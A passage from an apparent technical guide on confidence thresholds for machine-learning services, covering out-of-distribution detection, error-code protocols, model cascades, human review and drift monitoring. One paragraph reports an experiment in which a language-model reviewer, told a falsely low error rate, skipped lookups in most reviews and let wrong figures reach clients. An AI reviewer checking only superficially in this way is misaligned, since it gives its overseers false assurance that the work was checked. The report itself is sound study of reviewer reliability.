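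Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, tested whether examples of other problems help when the integrator has none of the problem that will actually occur. They built 24 monitors by applying four methods, including the low-score baseline, to each of two networks for each of three picture collections. They tested every monitor against nine threats, one at a time, of the same kinds that Guérin and colleagues had used. Each monitor again had to catch the network's errors without rejecting its right answers.

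The researchers chose each threshold in four ways: from ordinary pictures alone, or from ordinary pictures plus examples of the coming threat, the eight other threats, or all nine. Adding examples of only the coming threat worked best. Adding the other eight as well made the threshold worse, and when those eight were included, adding the coming threat made no significant difference. When the coming threat was unknown, ordinary pictures alone did at least as well as ordinary pictures plus other threats.

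That is surprising because more varied examples usually help in machine learning. Dang and colleagues examined one case closely and found that the pool contained both strange-looking pictures that the network classified correctly and near-normal ones that it misclassified. The scores for right and wrong answers spread out and overlapped, which moved the threshold away from the best value for any single threat.

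The measure that the threshold optimises matters too. The usual choice, F1, can reward a monitor for rejecting everything. If 60% of the tuning examples are errors, a monitor that rejects them all has a recall of 1, a precision of 0.6 and a respectable F1 of 0.75. In early trials, this happened in 116 of 864 experiments. Dang and colleagues recommend a different measure for unknown threats, the g-mean:

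g-mean = √(share of errors rejected × share of right answers accepted)

A monitor that rejects everything scores zero. Thresholds chosen this way also achieved a better balance than the common rule of accepting 95% of correct answers, though they rejected more correct answers.

An integrator should collect out-of-scope inputs that the application has already received, such as scanned documents on the adoption site, and use them to choose the threshold. Assorted odd pictures from the internet are a poor substitute.

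Thresholds set on training data can produce more false alarms than intended. In *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Balachandran (2026) set thresholds this way to give 10% false alarms in 96 settings with pictures, text and documents, but the rate on new in-scope data was 19.4%. Thresholds set on held-out data of the same kind as the test inputs gave 10.0%, which is another reason to use examples from the application itself.

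Some detectors adapt by learning from the unlabelled inputs they receive. Balachandran found that this can make detection worse when out-of-scope inputs are rare and arrive in bursts. Ordinary inputs came to make up more than 90% of the detectors' stored examples of "unfamiliar" inputs, and the average AUROC fell by 0.163.

### Why no detector can cover every unfamiliar input

A detector that examines only the input can't distinguish uses that differ only in their purpose, such as transcribing the same recording for subtitles or for a patient's record. Even when purpose isn't the problem, unlabelled inputs may not be enough to show which ones are out of scope. Balachandran proves this by comparing two situations. Suppose 1,000 inputs arrive, and the detector may flag at most 10% of ordinary inputs. In the first situation, all 1,000 are ordinary, but the application's users have changed, and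 145 inputs now look unusual. In the second, 950 are ordinary, 95 of which look unusual, and the other 50 are out of scope and look exactly like those 95. The detector receives the same 1,000 inputs in both situations. To stay within the 10% limit in the first, it can flag at most 100 of the 145 unusual inputs. In the second, it therefore catches at most 100/145, or 69%, of the out-of-scope inputs on average. Catching more would require labels or outside information.

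In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) prove that when in-scope and out-of-scope inputs can overlap in any way, no method of training a detector only on in-scope examples works for every case. Even when the two groups don't overlap, there isn't always a method that does. They conclude that one should design different detectors for different situations rather than expect a universal one.

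Many boundaries between in-scope and out-of-scope inputs can fit the same finite set of examples. Photographs of dogs, cats and rabbits don't determine whether a ferret belongs on a pet-adoption site, because a boundary that includes ferrets and one that excludes them both fit every example. A detector therefore relies on an assumption about inputs it hasn't seen, and any such assumption is wrong in some cases.

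Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, identify assumptions that make OOD detection solvable. One is that every in-scope input is at least some minimum distance from every out-of-scope one. A detector can then accept any input within that distance of a known in-scope example. It never accepts an out-of-scope input, and with enough examples it rejects hardly any in-scope ones.

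The number of examples needed can be very large, however. If inputs are described by two measurements, each divided into ten ranges, there are 100 combinations to cover with examples, and with ten measurements there are ten billion. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may do well partly because real data and the usual test collections have a helpful structure. House numbers, for example, are easy to tell from animals. A pet adoption site is more likely to receive a photograph of a toy dog, and a detector's success on house numbers is little guide to how it will handle the toy.

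## Acting on uncertain answers: error codes, review and escalation

The fifth premise of the argument for acting on high scores is that the program responds sensibly when an answer scores below the threshold. The program can withhold the answer, return it with a warning, or send the case to a person or a stronger model.

Withholding an uncertain answer takes the least work and suits applications where doing nothing does little harm. If the pet-adoption site leaves a doubtful photograph off the dogs page, visitors miss one dog. But in Flood-Depths, every skipped car makes the estimate of the flood less reliable. An application like that should at least record when it withholds an answer, so that "no flood" and "no usable answer" don't look the same.

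A warning works when the recipient can check the answer quickly and has a reason to. Someone dictating a message knows what they said, so an app can underline the doubtful words for them to check and correct. A warning sent to another program is of little use unless a developer has written code to handle it. In Dip and colleagues' test, warnings barely reduced the wrong answers that language models gave, while withholding the suspect figure nearly eliminated them.

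Human review makes sense if the harm from an error far outweighs the effort of a review, the decision can wait, and the reviewer is likely to do better than the model. A moderator, for example, can read the rest of a conversation before judging one message. Review is impractical for an automatic door because it has to respond immediately.

A stronger model can handle large volumes and often answers within seconds, but it helps only if it is better on the doubtful cases. It also can't supply facts that are missing from the input, such as whether a transcript is going into a patient's record.

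### The ML-On-Rails protocol

A program can choose between these responses only if it receives the reason an answer is missing or doubtful. *ML-On-Rails* (Abdelkader, Abdelrazek and colleagues, 2024) proposes a protocol that provides this reason in machine-readable form. Either the provider or the integrator can run it. With a closed cloud service, the integrator would put the protocol's checks in a wrapper between the application and the service.

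A request goes through these steps:

1. The application sends the input, along with settings for the checks. The developer can switch individual checks off or add others.
2. The wrapper validates the input. For a picture, this might mean checking its dimensions, contrast and resolution, and for a text, its language and length.
3. It looks for signs of an adversarial attack.
4. It checks whether the input is out-of-distribution.
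5. If the input passes, the model produces an answer.
6. The wrapper adds an explanation, using a method called SHAP that estimates how much each part of the input contributed to the answer.
7. The application receives a reply with one of three HTTP status codes, the standard codes that web servers return.

| Status | When the wrapper returns it | What the reply contains |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | The input passed every check | Labels, confidence scores and an explanation |
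| 400 | The input failed validation | The faulty attribute, its value and the expected value |
| 500 | A check found an out-of-distribution input or an attack | An error code, the check that raised it, the threshold and the model's confidence |

The researchers tried the protocol on MoveReminder, an app that encourages people with type 2 diabetes to be more active. One model uses smartwatch readings to classify the wearer's activity as one of six types, such as sitting or jogging. GPT-3.5, an older language model from OpenAI, then suggests something to do based on that activity, the weather, the place and the time.

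If the sensor data are corrupted, the first model still picks one of its six activities, and GPT-3.5 bases its advice on that. With the protocol in place, the wrapper returned a reply like this one, in which the message is shortened and the contents of "data" and the two identifiers are invented:

```
{
  "message": "The server detected a problem with the provided input.",
  "status_code": 500,
  "error_code": "OUT_OF_DISTRIBUTION",
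  "type": "InternalServerError",
  "source": "/mlwrapper/components/ood_detection",
  "data": {
    "attribute": "accelerometer",
    "threshold": 0.80,
    "model_confidence": 0.41
  },
  "request-id": "r-1042",
  "error-id": "e-0007"
}
```

The app then gave no advice and told the user about the problem. An engineer can use the identifiers to find the request in the logs and the "source" field to see which check to look at first.

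This demonstration covers one kind of fault, and Abdelkader and colleagues don't report how many corrupted readings the check missed or how many good ones it rejected. Checks on the input can't prevent mistakes on ordinary inputs. In the researchers' sample of MoveReminder's usual output, GPT-3.5 gave the time as 12:00 PM but advised against jogging partly because it was early in the morning. The protocol includes a separate check for invented content in a language model's text, but they don't report whether it would have caught this mistake.

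### Why status 500 is a poor choice

HTTP codes from 400 to 499 mean something was wrong with the request, and codes from 500 to 599 mean the server failed. ML-On-Rails returns 500 for an out-of-distribution input even though the server worked as designed.

Many programs automatically resend a request after a server error, since the fault may be temporary. The software that Rafe and Das used for their benchmark, for example, retried temporary service errors a limited number of times but recorded a model's rejection of a request as a refusal. Software like this could treat an out-of-distribution input as a temporary fault. If a wrapper returns a server error for 100 of 1,000 requests and the program retries each one three times, it sends 300 extra requests that will almost certainly fail too. Engineers may also get an alert about a broken server when someone has uploaded a batch of scanned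 documents.

The advantage of 500 is that most programs treat it as an error, so the failure is no longer silent. But 422, the code for a correctly formatted request that the server can't process, has the same advantage and doesn't normally trigger a retry. (A proxy that watches cloud services for changes uses 412, another code in the 400s.) Returning 422 could be seen as blaming users who followed all the documented rules, but that seems a minor drawback, particularly if the reply still includes "OUT_OF_DISTRIBUTION" as the reason.

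A service can also return 200 with a field such as "accepted: false". This most accurately describes what happened, but a program that checks only the status code would carry on as if it had an answer. Leaving the label out of the reply reduces that risk, because the program is more likely to stop when it tries to read one. Returning 200 is reasonable for ordinary low scores, which every integrator should expect, but 422 is better for inputs that a check has rejected.

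### A survey of 30 practitioners

Abdelkader, Abdelrazek and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Robustness in ML-enabled Software Systems*, asked 30 practitioners about their problems with machine learning and their opinion of the protocol. Respondents picked their top five production problems from a list. Silent failure got the most votes (19), followed by out-of-distribution data and lack of transparency (17 each).

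When asked how they find out that a model isn't working properly, 19 respondents mentioned feedback from users, 16 monitoring tools and 7 system crashes. Relying on users is risky when failures are silent, because users can report only what they notice. A landlord may notice that RoomR has filed a ceiling light under the wrong heading, but people who rely on a flood estimate don't see the cars that the program skipped.

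Respondents generally viewed the protocol favourably. After seeing an example, 23 found it easy to understand and use, and 24 considered its out-of-distribution check effective, but only 15 agreed that its error codes were effective. Before the example, 24 had agreed that a well-defined set of error codes was essential. Because the two questions about error codes were different, the lower figure doesn't mean that nine people changed their minds about error codes in general. Some respondents complained that the messages were too vague to help them fix the problem.

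They also asked for a clearer division between client errors and server errors. Abdelkader and colleagues adopted the suggestion but still classified out-of-distribution inputs as server errors, so the retry problem remains.

One respondent suggested that the out-of-distribution check should come before the model. In the published design it does, but some detection methods, such as rejecting inputs with a low top score, need the model's output first. The researchers acknowledge this and suggest using the Hellinger distance when the training data are available. Like SafeML's measures, it compares whole distributions, so it is poor at finding a single odd input.

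Other respondents worried that announcing a detected attack would help the attacker. The researchers answer that the messages are for engineers, not end users. That works if the integrator keeps the messages inside the application. But if a provider returns them to every customer, an attacker can be a customer and see both the threshold and the model's confidence, which could show how close each attempt came to passing. It would be safer to return a generic message and keep the details in an internal log, as the respondents proposed.

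The survey can't establish how common any of these problems is. The researchers recruited people through their own contacts, LinkedIn, Reddit and mailing lists. Of the 85 who agreed to take part, 33 finished the questionnaire and 30 met the criteria. Even if the sample had been random, a result of 19 out of 30 would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 44% to 80%. Only 11 respondents had used other companies' models through an online interface, as a cloud service's customers do. The respondents judged the protocol from an example, without having used it in their own work.

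### Escalating to a stronger model

In a cascade, one model answers every request and passes the ones it is unsure about to a second model. Only the escalated answers can change, so the accuracy of the pair is

accuracy of the cascade = accuracy of the first model + e × d

Here e is the share of requests that the first model escalates, and d is the second model's accuracy minus the first model's on those requests. If the second model does no better on those requests, the cascade does not improve accuracy, however good the second model is on average.

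Rafe and Das tested cascades on the 600 in-scope requests to a virtual assistant. A small open model, this-that-model-1.0, was right on 86.3% of them, and the hosted model Jev on 91.3%. When the small model sent Jev the 25% of requests it was least sure about, the pair was right on 92.7%. This gain of 6.4 percentage points over the small model alone came from a quarter of the requests, so Jev was about 26 points more accurate than the small model on those.

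The cascade cost 43% as much as sending every request to Jev. It scored 1.3 points higher, but that difference amounts to 8 requests and could easily be due to chance, so the two are best treated as performing equally well. The cascade could match Jev because the small model was about as accurate as Jev on the requests it kept.

The small model had an advantage here because its developers adapted it from a model trained on examples of the same 150 intents. Kev-9B, which had no such training, escalated 56% of the requests. Running Kev-9B on every request costs about 52% as much as running Jev, so the pair cost 108% as much as Jev alone and was no more accurate. A cascade saves money only if the first model's relative cost and the escalated share add up to less than 100%.

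How well a cascade works depends on the task as well as the model. On the workflow decisions, this-that-model-1.0 was right 59.7% of the time and escalated 94% of cases. As a result, the cascade cost 19% more than Jev and was right on 73.1% of decisions, compared with 73.2% for Jev.

Even the successful cascade may not be worth building. Jev costs about $0.11 per thousand of these requests and the cascade about $0.05, so an assistant with a million requests a month would save roughly $60 a month. This estimate assumes that the graphics processor running the small model is always busy, and an integrator with little traffic would also pay for idle time. Savings are larger when the second model is more expensive. Escalating 30% of requests to Gemma-4-31B matched that model's accuracy of 94.2% at 37% of its cost, which saves about $180 per million requests.

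None of these cascades rejects any requests, because the second model has to choose one of the 150 intents even when a request is out of scope. An integrator who needs to reject out-of-scope requests has to give the second model its own threshold or an "out of scope" option.

### How the threshold sets the reviewers' workload

If people review every unaccepted answer, the number of reviews is the number of requests multiplied by one minus the coverage. The table uses 10,000 requests a day and Jev's coverage at a 5% limit on risk. The 30 seconds per review is invented.

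| Task and way of choosing the threshold | Coverage | Reviews a day | Hours of work a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intents, separate data | 93% | 700 | 6 |
| Intents, Learn-then-Test | 52.8% | 4,720 | 39 |
| Workflow decisions, separate data | 17% | 8,300 | 69 |
| Workflow decisions, Learn-then-Test | 8.3% | 9,170 | 76 |

For intents, the looser threshold requires one person and the guaranteed threshold requires about five. For workflow decisions, people would still do most of the work under either threshold, so the integrator might do better to look for another model.

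Out-of-scope requests add to the review queue. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 requests are out of scope. At the threshold that accepts 92% of in-scope requests and 31% of out-of-scope ones, reviewers receive 720 in-scope requests and 690 out-of-scope ones. Out-of-scope requests are a tenth of the traffic but almost half of the reviews, so an integrator who estimated the workload from in-scope examples alone would hire too few reviewers.

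At 30 seconds each, those 1,410 reviews take nearly 12 hours. One reviewer working eight hours can complete 960, so the backlog grows by 450 cases a day. If the integrator responds by lowering the threshold, the error rate depends on how many reviewers are available. Sometimes that is unavoidable, but the integrator should decide it deliberately, after considering the consequences of errors.

### Review tools in 2026

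Some large providers have stopped offering ready-made review queues or are winding them down. Amazon Augmented AI (A2I) connects AWS's models to human reviewers. AWS's *Use Cases and Examples Using Amazon A2I* explains that a customer can set a condition, such as a confidence threshold, for the image service Rekognition or the document service Textract. When an answer meets the condition, the service creates a review task and passes on the input. According to AWS, the reviewers can be the customer's employees, an outside company's staff or workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks.

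A2I can also send reviewers a random sample of the model's answers, according to AWS's *Using Amazon Augmented AI for Human Review*. Any review system should do this, because a queue of low-scoring answers leaves out the mistakes that received high scores. If the adoption site's service labels a cat "dog" with a score of 0.95, reviewers will find the error only by checking accepted answers.

AWS closed A2I to new customers on 30 July 2026. Existing customers can still use it, but AWS plans no new features. Mechanical Turk and a related labelling service closed to new customers on the same date, according to The Decoder's *Amazon sunsets Mechanical Turk, the original "Artificial Artificial Intelligence"*. Classmethod's *Here is a summary of AWS service terminations and maintenance mode transitions* (2026) lists no recommended replacement for A2I. Google withdrew Document AI's review feature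 after 16 January 2025, and Google Cloud's *Human-in-the-Loop Overview* refers customers to partner companies.

Providers still supply confidence scores and advice on when to involve a person. In an example for reading invoices, Microsoft sends the document to manual review if the confidence score for the invoice total is below 0.80. It suggests a lower threshold for a comments field and a higher one for a contract's end date. Microsoft's *Azure Content Understanding GPT-5 Series Guide* (2026) recommends setting a separate threshold for each field and recalibrating after every model change. It also advises against using the small GPT-5 Mini and Nano models when confidence scores matter, because their scores are significantly worse.

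Some doubtful cases don't need human review. Microsoft (2026) mentions additional validation as an alternative. For example, a program can check whether the individual amounts on an invoice add up to the total.

### Whether reviewers catch the model's errors

Review reduces errors only if the reviewer is more accurate than the model on the cases in the queue. Automation bias may prevent this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines it as relying too much on automated output and discounting information that contradicts it. The report cites evidence of this bias in medical diagnosis and other fields, and notes that its strength appears to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable.

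*Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of error. People make errors of commission when they follow wrong advice, and errors of omission when they miss a problem that the system didn't flag. Both can occur in an application with a threshold, where a reviewer may approve a wrong answer in the review queue and staff may assume that everything outside the queue is fine.

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested whether sending doubtful cases to people improves accuracy. They gave the same questions to OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and more than 420 people recruited online. The questions covered general knowledge, long documents and detecting deception, among other things. On the 952 test questions, the model was right 68.9% of the time, and the participants' majority answer was right 49.9% of the time.

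The best rule for choosing between the person's answer and the model's used the confidence of both and was right 69.3% of the time. That is a gain of about four questions, and the experiment was much too small to distinguish it from no gain. People were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of the questions, so a perfect rule would have reached about 78%, but the model's confidence was too weak a signal to identify those questions. On the deception tasks, where people came closest to the model or beat it, confidence was no better than chance at separating the model's right answers from its wrong ones.

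On the questions where the model was least confident, it was right 37.7% of the time and people were right only 28.4% of the time, so plain review by these participants would have made the results worse. Questions that are hard for a model are often hard for people too, so an integrator should measure reviewers' accuracy on cases from the review queue. An average over all cases would overstate their accuracy on the queue, and the cost rule would then set the threshold too high.

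When participants saw the model's two most likely answers with short explanations, their accuracy on these questions rose to 38.3%. Nearly all the benefit came from questions the model had answered correctly, where accuracy rose by 17.4 points. The rise on questions the model got wrong was 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant. Participants tended to fix on the first suggestion even when the second was right.

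Xu and colleagues call this overreliance. The figures support a slightly weaker claim, since the suggestions didn't lower average accuracy on the questions the model got wrong. The suggestions mostly failed to help people correct the model, which is the purpose of review. The study used one model and participants with no special expertise, so a radiologist or an experienced moderator might do much better.

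Reviewers' beliefs about the model can also affect how carefully they check. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes an experiment in which the reviewer was a language model. When the researchers told it that 3% of drafts contained errors, although the true rate was 30%, it looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure reached the client in 22.5% of cases. When they gave it the true rate, it always looked something up and no wrong figure reached the client. People may react differently, but the result is directly relevant to applications that use a language model as the reviewer.

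Telling reviewers a model's overall accuracy can unintentionally mislead them about the answers in their queue. Jev is right on 91.3% of the in-scope requests to the virtual assistant, so 1,000 requests produce about 87 errors. At the threshold that accepts 92% of requests, about 43 of those errors are among the 920 accepted answers. The other 44 are among the 80 answers in the queue, so more than half of the answers reviewers see are wrong.

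One way to reduce overreliance, according to *Trusting the Tool*, is to have reviewers decide before they see the model's answer. *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) notes that people rate such measures less favourably than interfaces that demand less effort. The amount of extra work depends on the task. A reviewer can tell at once whether a photograph shows a dog, so hiding the label adds almost no work. For a transcript, deciding first would mean typing out the whole recording, so it makes more sense to link each doubtful sentence to the matching audio.

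Explanations are a less reliable remedy for overreliance. They reduce it when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the task from scratch, but they can also increase it. For example, a box around the part of an image labelled "dog" helps because the reviewer can look inside it, while a fluent paragraph about why an invoice is probably genuine is much harder to check.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide to AI systems that write software, lists ways a human check can fail even when the reviewer is conscientious: the reviewer may see too little, arrive too late, have no practical way to check the work or lack the authority to stop it. The Washington County deputies saw too little, and the doctors who used Nabla's tool had no recording to check their notes against.

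## Monitoring a threshold after the service or its inputs change

The sixth premise of the argument for acting on high scores is that nothing important changes after the integrator chooses the threshold. Three kinds of change can make a good threshold unsuitable.

The provider may update the model, which can change the label or score for the same input. *Beware the evolving 'intelligent' web service!* (Cummaudo, Barnett and colleagues, 2020) gives the fictional example of Pam, who builds a fall detector for a care home. It uses a cloud service to find people in camera pictures, and staff check the uncertain cases. Three months later, the staff complain that they have far too many cases to check. The service has started to label some people "child" instead of "person".

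The application's inputs may change while the model stays the same. If the pet-adoption site launches a phone app, for example, it may receive more dark and blurred photographs than it did when its staff chose the threshold.

The right answers may also change, even if the model and the inputs don't. For example, a word can become an insult, and moderators then want the program to block comments that it used to let through.

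Each change leaves different traces:

| What changed | Replies to a fixed set of old inputs | Scores on live inputs | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Usually change | Usually change | Send the old inputs again |
| The inputs | Stay the same | Usually change | Compare live scores with earlier ones |
| The right answers | Stay the same | Stay the same | Label recent inputs afresh |

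### The same pictures every eight days

Cummaudo and colleagues sent 6,680 pictures to one popular image service every eight days from November 2018 to March 2019 and received 146,960 replies. Between the first and last replies, the top label changed for 331 pictures, or about 5%. The interface stayed the same, and the provider's release notes contained little about the changes.

The researchers sorted the 331 changes by hand. In 78 cases the new label was more general ("tennis" became "sports"), and in 62 it was more specific ("natural foods" became "granny smith"). In the other 191 it described a different aspect of the picture, as when "neighbourhood" became "blue". The scores for those two labels were 0.925 and 0.927, so a program with a threshold of 0.9 would have accepted both.

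*Losing Confidence in Quality* (2019) reports a companion study of three services. One of them changed the top label for 16.19% of the pictures from the researchers' own photo libraries and 5.85% of those from a public collection. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 5%, because the two studies counted changes differently. When the top label stayed the same, scores differed by at most about 0.00001, so these services gave almost identical scores until something in them changed.

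### A proxy that watches for changes

Cummaudo and colleagues propose a proxy, a program that sits between the application and the service. Pam would use it like this:

1. She makes a benchmark dataset from pictures taken in the care home.
2. She sets the tolerance rules: the most labels to request, the lowest acceptable score, how far a label's score may move, how many labels a reply may gain or lose, and which labels must be present.
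3. The proxy sends the benchmark dataset to the service and stores the replies. It then creates a behaviour token, which encodes the rules and the service's current behaviour, and gives it to the application.
4. The application attaches the token to every request. As long as it matches the proxy's own token, the proxy forwards the picture and returns the service's answer.
5. On a schedule, such as once a day, the proxy sends the benchmark dataset again. If the new replies break a rule, the application's token is no longer valid.
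6. The proxy rejects the next request that carries the old token. It returns status 412, "Precondition Failed", with the reason and the replies that broke the rule.

Status 412 is the standard code for a request whose condition no longer holds. Here the condition is that the service still behaves as it did when Pam tested it. She can instead have the proxy return the answer as usual and either send a warning to another address or log the problem.

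The milder responses are probably the better default. One changed label on one benchmark picture invalidates the token, and the proxy then blocks every request. That may be right for a care home whose staff can take over, but it would stop a photo album from working because of a single picture.

The researchers tested the proxy on the 331 pictures they already knew had changed. It found 1,334 added labels, 1,127 dropped labels and 1,054 changes in score. The test shows that the rules detect the changes they were written for, but it doesn't measure how often the proxy would raise an alarm over something harmless. No developers had tried the proxy.

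### The sheep and the tolerance of 0.01

In this test, the proxy allowed a label's score to move by at most 0.01. For a picture of a sheep, the top label in November was "sheep", with a score of 0.9622. In March the top label was "mammal", and "sheep" had dropped to third place even though its score had risen to 0.9816. The rise of 0.0194 exceeded the limit, so the proxy returned 412.

Whether this alarm was useful depends on the program. A program that searches the whole reply for "sheep" with a score of at least 0.9 would make the same decision in both months, so the alarm would be a nuisance. If the program reads only the top label, it would have stopped finding the sheep, and its developer would need the alarm. But the reason given, a change in confidence, would mislead the developer about what went wrong.

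A tolerance of 0.01 is nearly a thousand times the ordinary variation in the companion study, so it is good for detecting a change in the model but poor for checking whether the threshold still works. To check the threshold, the integrator can run the old and new replies through the application's code and count the benchmark pictures on which its decision differs. It is much better to base an alarm on the number of those decisions that are now wrong, weighted by how serious each kind of error is.

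The right tolerance also depends on the service. Jev's scores come in steps of 0.01, so a single step would reach the limit. Rafe and Das sent Jev the same 40 cases five times to measure how much its answers varied when nothing was known to have changed. An integrator can do the same and set the tolerance just above that variation.

### The cost of frequent re-testing

Providers charge for every benchmark picture, so a developer pays more to detect changes sooner. *HAPI* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2022) recorded a price of $15 per 10,000 pictures for Google's image labelling. At that price, one run of the 6,680 pictures costs about $10. Running them every eight days costs about $460 a year, and daily runs cost about $3,660.

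A smaller benchmark dataset reduces the cost of testing. With 500 pictures, a daily test costs about $270 a year and a weekly one about $40. But a weekly test leaves a change unnoticed for three and a half days on average. In that time, an application with 1,000 requests a day would process about 3,500 requests with a threshold that may no longer be suitable.

An integrator can avoid much of this trade-off by frequently sending a few fixed inputs to check whether the model has changed. The full benchmark dataset is then needed only after a change, or at longer intervals as a precaution.

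### Labelling services from 2020 to 2023

Later work by Chen and colleagues found changes in many more services. They tested image, speech and text services from Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and others between 2020 and 2022, and performance changed in more than 60% of the 63 combinations of service and test dataset.

The same update can help one application and harm another. Google's image service became 1% less accurate on one collection and 3.7% more accurate on a second. Accuracy can also stay stable or rise on average while new errors appear. IBM's speech service became 4% more accurate at recognising spoken digits from 2020 to 2021, but it changed its answer for 20.6% of the recordings. If the 4% gain is in percentage points, up to about 8% of the recordings could have gone from right to wrong while about 12% went from wrong to right.

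A service's scores for identical text can change enough to greatly alter how many texts exceed a fixed threshold. The Perspective API scores how toxic a comment is, and researchers usually count anything above 0.5 as toxic. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) re-scored about 99,000 short texts that other researchers had scored by September 2020. The number above 0.5 had fallen from 21,744 to 11,676. A program that blocked everything above 0.5 would have blocked 22% of these texts in 2020 and 12% in 2023.

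The new scores may well be better. People's views of what counts as toxic also change, and re-scoring old texts can't show whether the service has moved closer to those views or further from them. Finding out would require new judgments from people. The service's maintainers say they can't announce every update and that scores may change without notice.

### Language-model services in 2025 and 2026

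Log-probabilities make frequent checks of language models very cheap. For *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues sent the letter "x" every hour to 189 endpoints, each of which was one model at one provider. They asked for one token in reply and compared the average log-probabilities of the possible tokens before and after each point in time.

Over more than four months, they found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. All but three affected models with public weights, which users might expect to be more stable. None affected OpenAI's 19 endpoints. The changes are "suspected" because providers didn't confirm them. Lambda and Nebius replied that they couldn't share details, and xAI and Fireworks didn't reply.

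At OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices, this hourly check costs about $0.14 a year, compared with $332 for hourly re-testing on 100 algebra questions. It also detected smaller changes to the model. But it can't distinguish a harmful update from a harmless change of hardware, so a labelled benchmark dataset is still needed alongside it.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that detects changes to a model using only the text of its replies. The researchers developed it because only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log-probabilities. The method searches for short inputs on which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely output. On these inputs, the model sometimes outputs one token and sometimes the other, even at the lowest temperature setting. A tiny change to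 the model breaks the tie, after which the model outputs the same token every time.

The method checks five such inputs three times each. If two tokens are equally likely, an unchanged model gives three identical answers to one input a quarter of the time, but to all five only about once in 1,000 checks (0.25⁵ ≈ 0.001). The researchers monitored 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found 8 lasting changes. One matched an entry in Together AI's public change log, which showed that the provider had redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different, larger model. Hourly checks would cost about $0.52 per endpoint per year. The method works poorly on services that hide the model's reasoning, because they don't show the first token.

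### Pinned versions, moving aliases and retirement

An integrator can often avoid unannounced updates by requesting a pinned version, a model name that the provider promises to keep attached to one model. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) quotes Anthropic's rule that the company doesn't update the weights or configuration of an existing model ID.

A pinned model's behaviour can still change. The study that quotes Anthropic's rule used one pinned Claude ID throughout, yet one component of the bias it measured halved while another stayed exactly the same. According to the study, no setting in a request controls the software that serves the model.

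The evidence on whether OpenAI's dated model versions stay unchanged is mixed. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) found a strong effect in gpt-4o-2024-08-06 in May 2026 and none in June. The paper concludes that OpenAI must have updated the model silently. That seems too confident, because the effect was exactly zero in all eight June runs, which could also result from a fault in the experiment's software, although the paper reports checking the procedure and the model name. *Does ISO-Grounded NFR Specification Improve LLM Code Generation?* (2026) repeated 164 programming tasks on gpt-5.4-2026-03-05 after several months and found no strong evidence of a change.

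A moving alias is a name such as "latest" that the provider can point to a new model at any time. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) reports that in July 2026 "gemini-flash-latest" pointed to Gemini 3.5 Flash and "deepseek-chat" to DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Neither alias moved during that study, but an integrator who uses a moving alias can end up with a threshold chosen for a different model. Rafe and Das requested version 1.13.0 of Jev by number because "jev-latest" moves without notice.

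Pinned versions don't stay available forever. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) measured fifteen hosted models between 30 May and 11 June 2026, and by 17 August ten were no longer available. If the provider switches off a retired model's name, requests to it produce an error. Together's redirect is more dangerous for a threshold because the old name still works but returns another model's answers.

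An integrator who pins a version misses improvements and has to move to a new version by the provider's deadline. Pinning is still the better choice for an application with a threshold, because the integrator can test the new version before switching.

Older labelling services may not let developers choose a model version. In 2020, Cummaudo and colleagues found that developers couldn't request the model from a particular date. Developers who use such a service have to rely on repeated tests and on the version number in the reply, if there is one.

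### Monitoring without labels

Testing with fixed inputs can't detect a change in what users send. The integrator has to monitor live traffic to detect that, and the correct answers for live traffic are usually unknown.

The simplest measure is the acceptance rate, or coverage. In the earlier example, the adoption site accepted 39 of 100 photographs as dogs. If it receives 1,000 photographs a week and nothing changes, chance alone will typically move the weekly rate by about 1.5 percentage points from 39%. A rate below 34% or above 44% would be worth investigating.

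The acceptance rate can stay the same while the scores on either side of the threshold change, so it helps to compare the whole distribution of scores as well. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026) names two standard tools for this: the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which is based on the distance that SafeML uses, and the population stability index, which compares the share of values in each band with the share in an earlier period.

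Checking more often raises the chance of a false alarm. With limits three standard errors from the usual rate, as in this example, an unchanged process sets off an alarm in about 1 check in 370. The chance of at least one false alarm in a year is about 13% with weekly checks and about 63% with daily checks on equally large samples. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) describes a monitor that instead accumulates evidence across checks, using statistics designed for tests that may stop at any time.

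An integrator can also estimate accuracy from the scores themselves. If the scores are calibrated, the expected accuracy of n accepted answers with scores s₁ to sₙ is simply their average:

estimated accuracy = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n

Suppose five accepted answers have scores of 0.98, 0.96, 0.95, 0.92 and 0.89. The average is 0.94, so about 6% of such answers should be wrong. If the average later falls to 0.85, the estimated error rate rises to 15%, and the integrator has a reason to investigate.

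The estimate fails when the model makes more errors but its scores stay high. Suppose the adoption site accepts 900 photographs with an average score of 0.94, and 54 of them (6%) are mislabeled. A toy shop then starts uploading pictures of plush dogs, and the service labels 100 of them "dog" with a score of 0.97. The average over all 1,000 accepted photographs rises to 0.943, so the estimated error rate falls to 5.7%. The true rate is (54 + 100) / 1,000, or 15.4%. The acceptance rate may rise too, but more uploads of real dogs would have the same effect.

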